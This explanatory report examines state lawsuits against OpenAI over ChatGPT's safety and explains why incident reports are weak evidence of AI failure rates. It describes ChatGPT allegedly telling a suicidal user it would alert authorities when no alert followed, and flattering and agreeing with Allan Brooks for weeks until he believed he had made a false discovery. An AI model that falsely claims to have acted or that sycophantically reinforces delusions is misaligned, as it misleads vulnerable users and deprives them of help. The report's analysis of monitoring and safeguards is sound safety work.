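State attorneys general (2026) warned OpenAI in a letter on 4 August that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked it to preserve all material about the intrusion. In November, California sued the company, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

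### What the states allege about monitoring

Eight other states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states argue that whistleblowers and others inside the company had given it reason to know of the dangers, but that it did too little about them and moved from one release to the next without enough safety testing.

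OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" but conceded that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It pointed to parental controls and break reminders, and asked for policies that cover the whole industry. It also said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. An average is weak evidence about the users most at risk. If 98 teenagers in 100 used ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and two used it for four hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

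The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, makes more specific claims about monitoring and response. It alleges that parents receive alerts only if they have linked their account to their child's, and only in "limited situations". It also repeats an allegation from a lawsuit over the suicide of Joshua Enneking that ChatGPT told him it would alert the authorities if he described an imminent plan, and that no alert followed.

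If that is true, the model's output described a safeguard that the surrounding software did not carry out. Language models can easily produce a promise to call for help, because it is a likely continuation of a conversation about danger. The helpline's assistant could likewise write "I have told the gas emergency line" when it has no connection to that line. The city can prevent this more reliably with ordinary software than with a better model. The software should write every confirmation of an action, after the action has succeeded, and a check should block any model draft containing a claim to have called somebody.

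Florida also alleges that OpenAI cut the safety testing of GPT-4o from months to one week in 2024 to release it a day before a Google product, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. Longer testing might have revealed other dangers, but not necessarily flattery, since OpenAI still had no release test for it a year later.

One of Florida's examples shows how harm can build up over a long conversation. According to the complaint, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks over several weeks that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. A guard that checked each message separately could have passed nearly all of them. These percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison to ordinary conversations, because an assistant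 helping with a sensible project also agrees most of the time.

Regulators have raised the same concern about other companies. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, which covers the state's suit against Character.AI, reports that attorneys general are worried about a lack of monitoring after release.

### What incident reports cannot show

Incident reports record only failures. When a guardrail stops dangerous advice, the user sees a preset message and no journalist hears of it. The reports also don't give the total number of conversations, so they can't establish a failure rate. Seven incidents among billions of conversations could mean that controls nearly always work, or that people outside the companies almost never learn of a failure.

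Failures in public are much more likely to become known. Grok accounts for three of the seven incidents in the table, but anyone can read its replies on X, whereas only the user and the company can see an ordinary chat, as Belli (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*. Grok's share is therefore not evidence that it fails more often than other chatbots. OpenAI's share is also hard to interpret, because ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market, according to the states' filings, and would attract more lawsuits than its rivals even if all were equally safe.

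This selection hides bias almost completely. Gemini's errors became known because a single image could look absurd. A ranking that makes one community wait 0.8 days longer for repairs produces no such image or angry post, and the tenants who wait longer don't know how long others wait. The absence of such cases from the news doesn't indicate how common they are.

Several reports can also describe the same event. The eight October lawsuits share lawyers and large identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations. Florida's complaint takes many of its examples from news articles and earlier private lawsuits, and journalists then reported on the complaint. Reports can also disagree on basic facts. For the Tumbler Ridge attack, Bloomberg Government reports eight dead and about 25 injured, The Standard reports eight dead and 27 injured, and Florida says the attacker killed nine.

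Incident databases, which collect reports of this kind, inherit these problems. They also use different criteria for what counts as an incident, as participants in NIST's workshops noted, so one database may count 20 lawsuits over one model as a single incident while another counts 20. A rising total may mean that systems have become more dangerous, but it can also result from wider use or more reporting. If the number of users doubles and journalists become one and a half times as likely to report each failure, the total triples even if the failure rate stays the same.

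The cause of a harm is even harder to establish. Some of a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users will die by suicide whatever it writes, and people in distress may be especially likely to use one. A transcript can prove that a reply broke the company's policy, and so that a guardrail failed, but it usually cannot prove that the person would have lived if the reply had been different.

Operators can learn much more about their own incidents than outsiders can. If a tenant complained that the helpline had told her to take out an alarm's battery, the city could search its records for every reply that drew on the same page of the manual. It might find that one of 40 replies was bad, or that 30 were, and it would know which tenants to call that day.
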